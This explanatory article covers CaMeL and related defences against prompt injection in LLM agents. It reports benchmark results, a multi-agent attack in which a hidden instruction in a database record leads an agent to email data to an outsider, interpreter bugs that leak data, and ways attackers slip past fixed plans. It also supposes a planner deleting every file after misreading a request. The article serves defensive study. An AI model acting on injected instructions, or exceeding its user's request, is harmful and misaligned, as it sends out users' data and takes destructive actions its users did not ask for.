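Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time and the agent completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results for an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Both papers compare CaMeL with their own systems, so they may understate its performance.

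Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent coordinating the others, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
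| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps it. A result of 0 in 949 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, and the researchers warn that a stronger, adaptive attacker might do better against the undefended model. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust its zeros. The planner writes the program without seeing the email, so no email can add a step to it, even one that nobody has tested.

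On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete program in advance.

These tests had no data policies switched on, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured the effect of the policies by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. A second model's completed runs fell from 34 to 18. With so few tasks, these figures are very uncertain, but the fall is large in both models.

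The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished. But only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them, so the policies prevented few attacks on this benchmark, and they had major drawbacks. They would matter more against an attacker who knows the design and tries to change the data, as with Bob's address.

### One agent's data becomes another's instruction

The few attacks in the table that got past CaMeL all succeeded at the point where one agent passed work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither agent's planner reads the records, so both follow their original programs.

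The coordinator's program then inserts the summary into a sentence, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and passes the sentence to a notification agent. That agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner follows the hidden instruction and writes a program that also sends the email.

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' successor to CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values that the receiving agent's planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is essentially the earlier parameterised query, with the summary in place of the customer's name.

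Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems in which each agent takes orders from only one other agent. Extending it to agents that share a message board, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, is still an open problem.

### Bugs in the interpreter

Code that enforces a safety rule can itself be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter treated the result as trusted.

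They also found a subtler leak. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true", then changes it to "false" unless the user's bank balance is above some threshold. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is above the threshold. A later line can use the variable to decide whether to email a stranger.

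These are implementation bugs, and programmers can remove them. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used software to check a proof that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, and secrets cannot affect public ones, unless the program explicitly permits it. The proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. Such a proof is possible because the property concerns where data comes from, not whether the model judged a request correctly.

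Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests that map against rules. One rule requires approval from the incident response team to disconnect a computer from a network. If any path would disconnect a computer without that approval, CaMeLoT rejects the program before it calls any tool and reports the path to the planner so the planner can try again.

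### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out this principle and describes six patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
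|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little, unless an action on the list is itself harmful |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misjudged |
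| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that came before the removal |

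"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends map-reduce or a dual LLM for an assistant that screens CVs, one of its ten case studies. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model would read each CV and return only a score. An instruction hidden in a CV could still raise that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower a rival's or send out an invitation.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several design patterns.

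David C quotes a simpler rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers should therefore have no tools that the strangers couldn't be trusted with. Hardy's compiler was fixed in the same way, by opening a user's file with the user's own permissions.

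If the rule were applied strictly to a single model, the assistant couldn't send the budget, because Bob has no right to send the user's files. CaMeL can complete the task because it uses two models. One reads Bob's email but has no privileges, and the other plans how to send the budget without reading the email.

### Tasks that need a change of plan

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most of the ordinary tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent that finds an unexpected file can open it only if the planner foresaw the possibility, whereas an ordinary agent can decide to open it when it finds it. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the coordinator's program continued as if the dates matched. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower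 than defences that only filter or mark the text.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planner has to allow for every window and pop-up in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. The resulting programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and kept at most 57% of leading models' performance.

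More branches also give an attacker more opportunities. If the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate one, and the agent will click on it. The interpreter allows the click because it is part of the plan. A policy would help little, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for the policy to check.

### Rules that people have to write

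The budget example works only if someone records who may read the budget and decides which emails need confirmation. The banking results show that strict policies block useful work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people who see too many confirmation requests tire of them and start to approve unsafe ones, so asking the user more often isn't a complete solution. Willison adds that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help end users, because developers have to build them in.

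Garby and colleagues tried another compromise. Their planner can declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, for example when the user has asked it to pay a bill. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Security again partly depends on the model's judgement, though the model makes that judgement before it reads any untrusted text.

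### When the request itself leads to harm

Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what its user asked, and checking where the data came from couldn't reveal the fraud, because the user had chosen to rely on that file.

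In a similar task, the user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any of them. The program was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it gave that text nearly as much control as a direct prompt injection would. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded this way.

CaMeL trusts both the user's request and the planner's interpretation of it. If a user asks for a tidier desktop and the planner writes a program that deletes every file, no untrusted text is involved, and a policy based on the source of the data will allow the deletions. A developer could add a rule that limits deletions, but only after thinking of that misreading. CaMeL doesn't prevent self-jailbreaking either, because if the planner writes a program for a harmful request, the interpreter will run it unless the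 program breaks some other rule.
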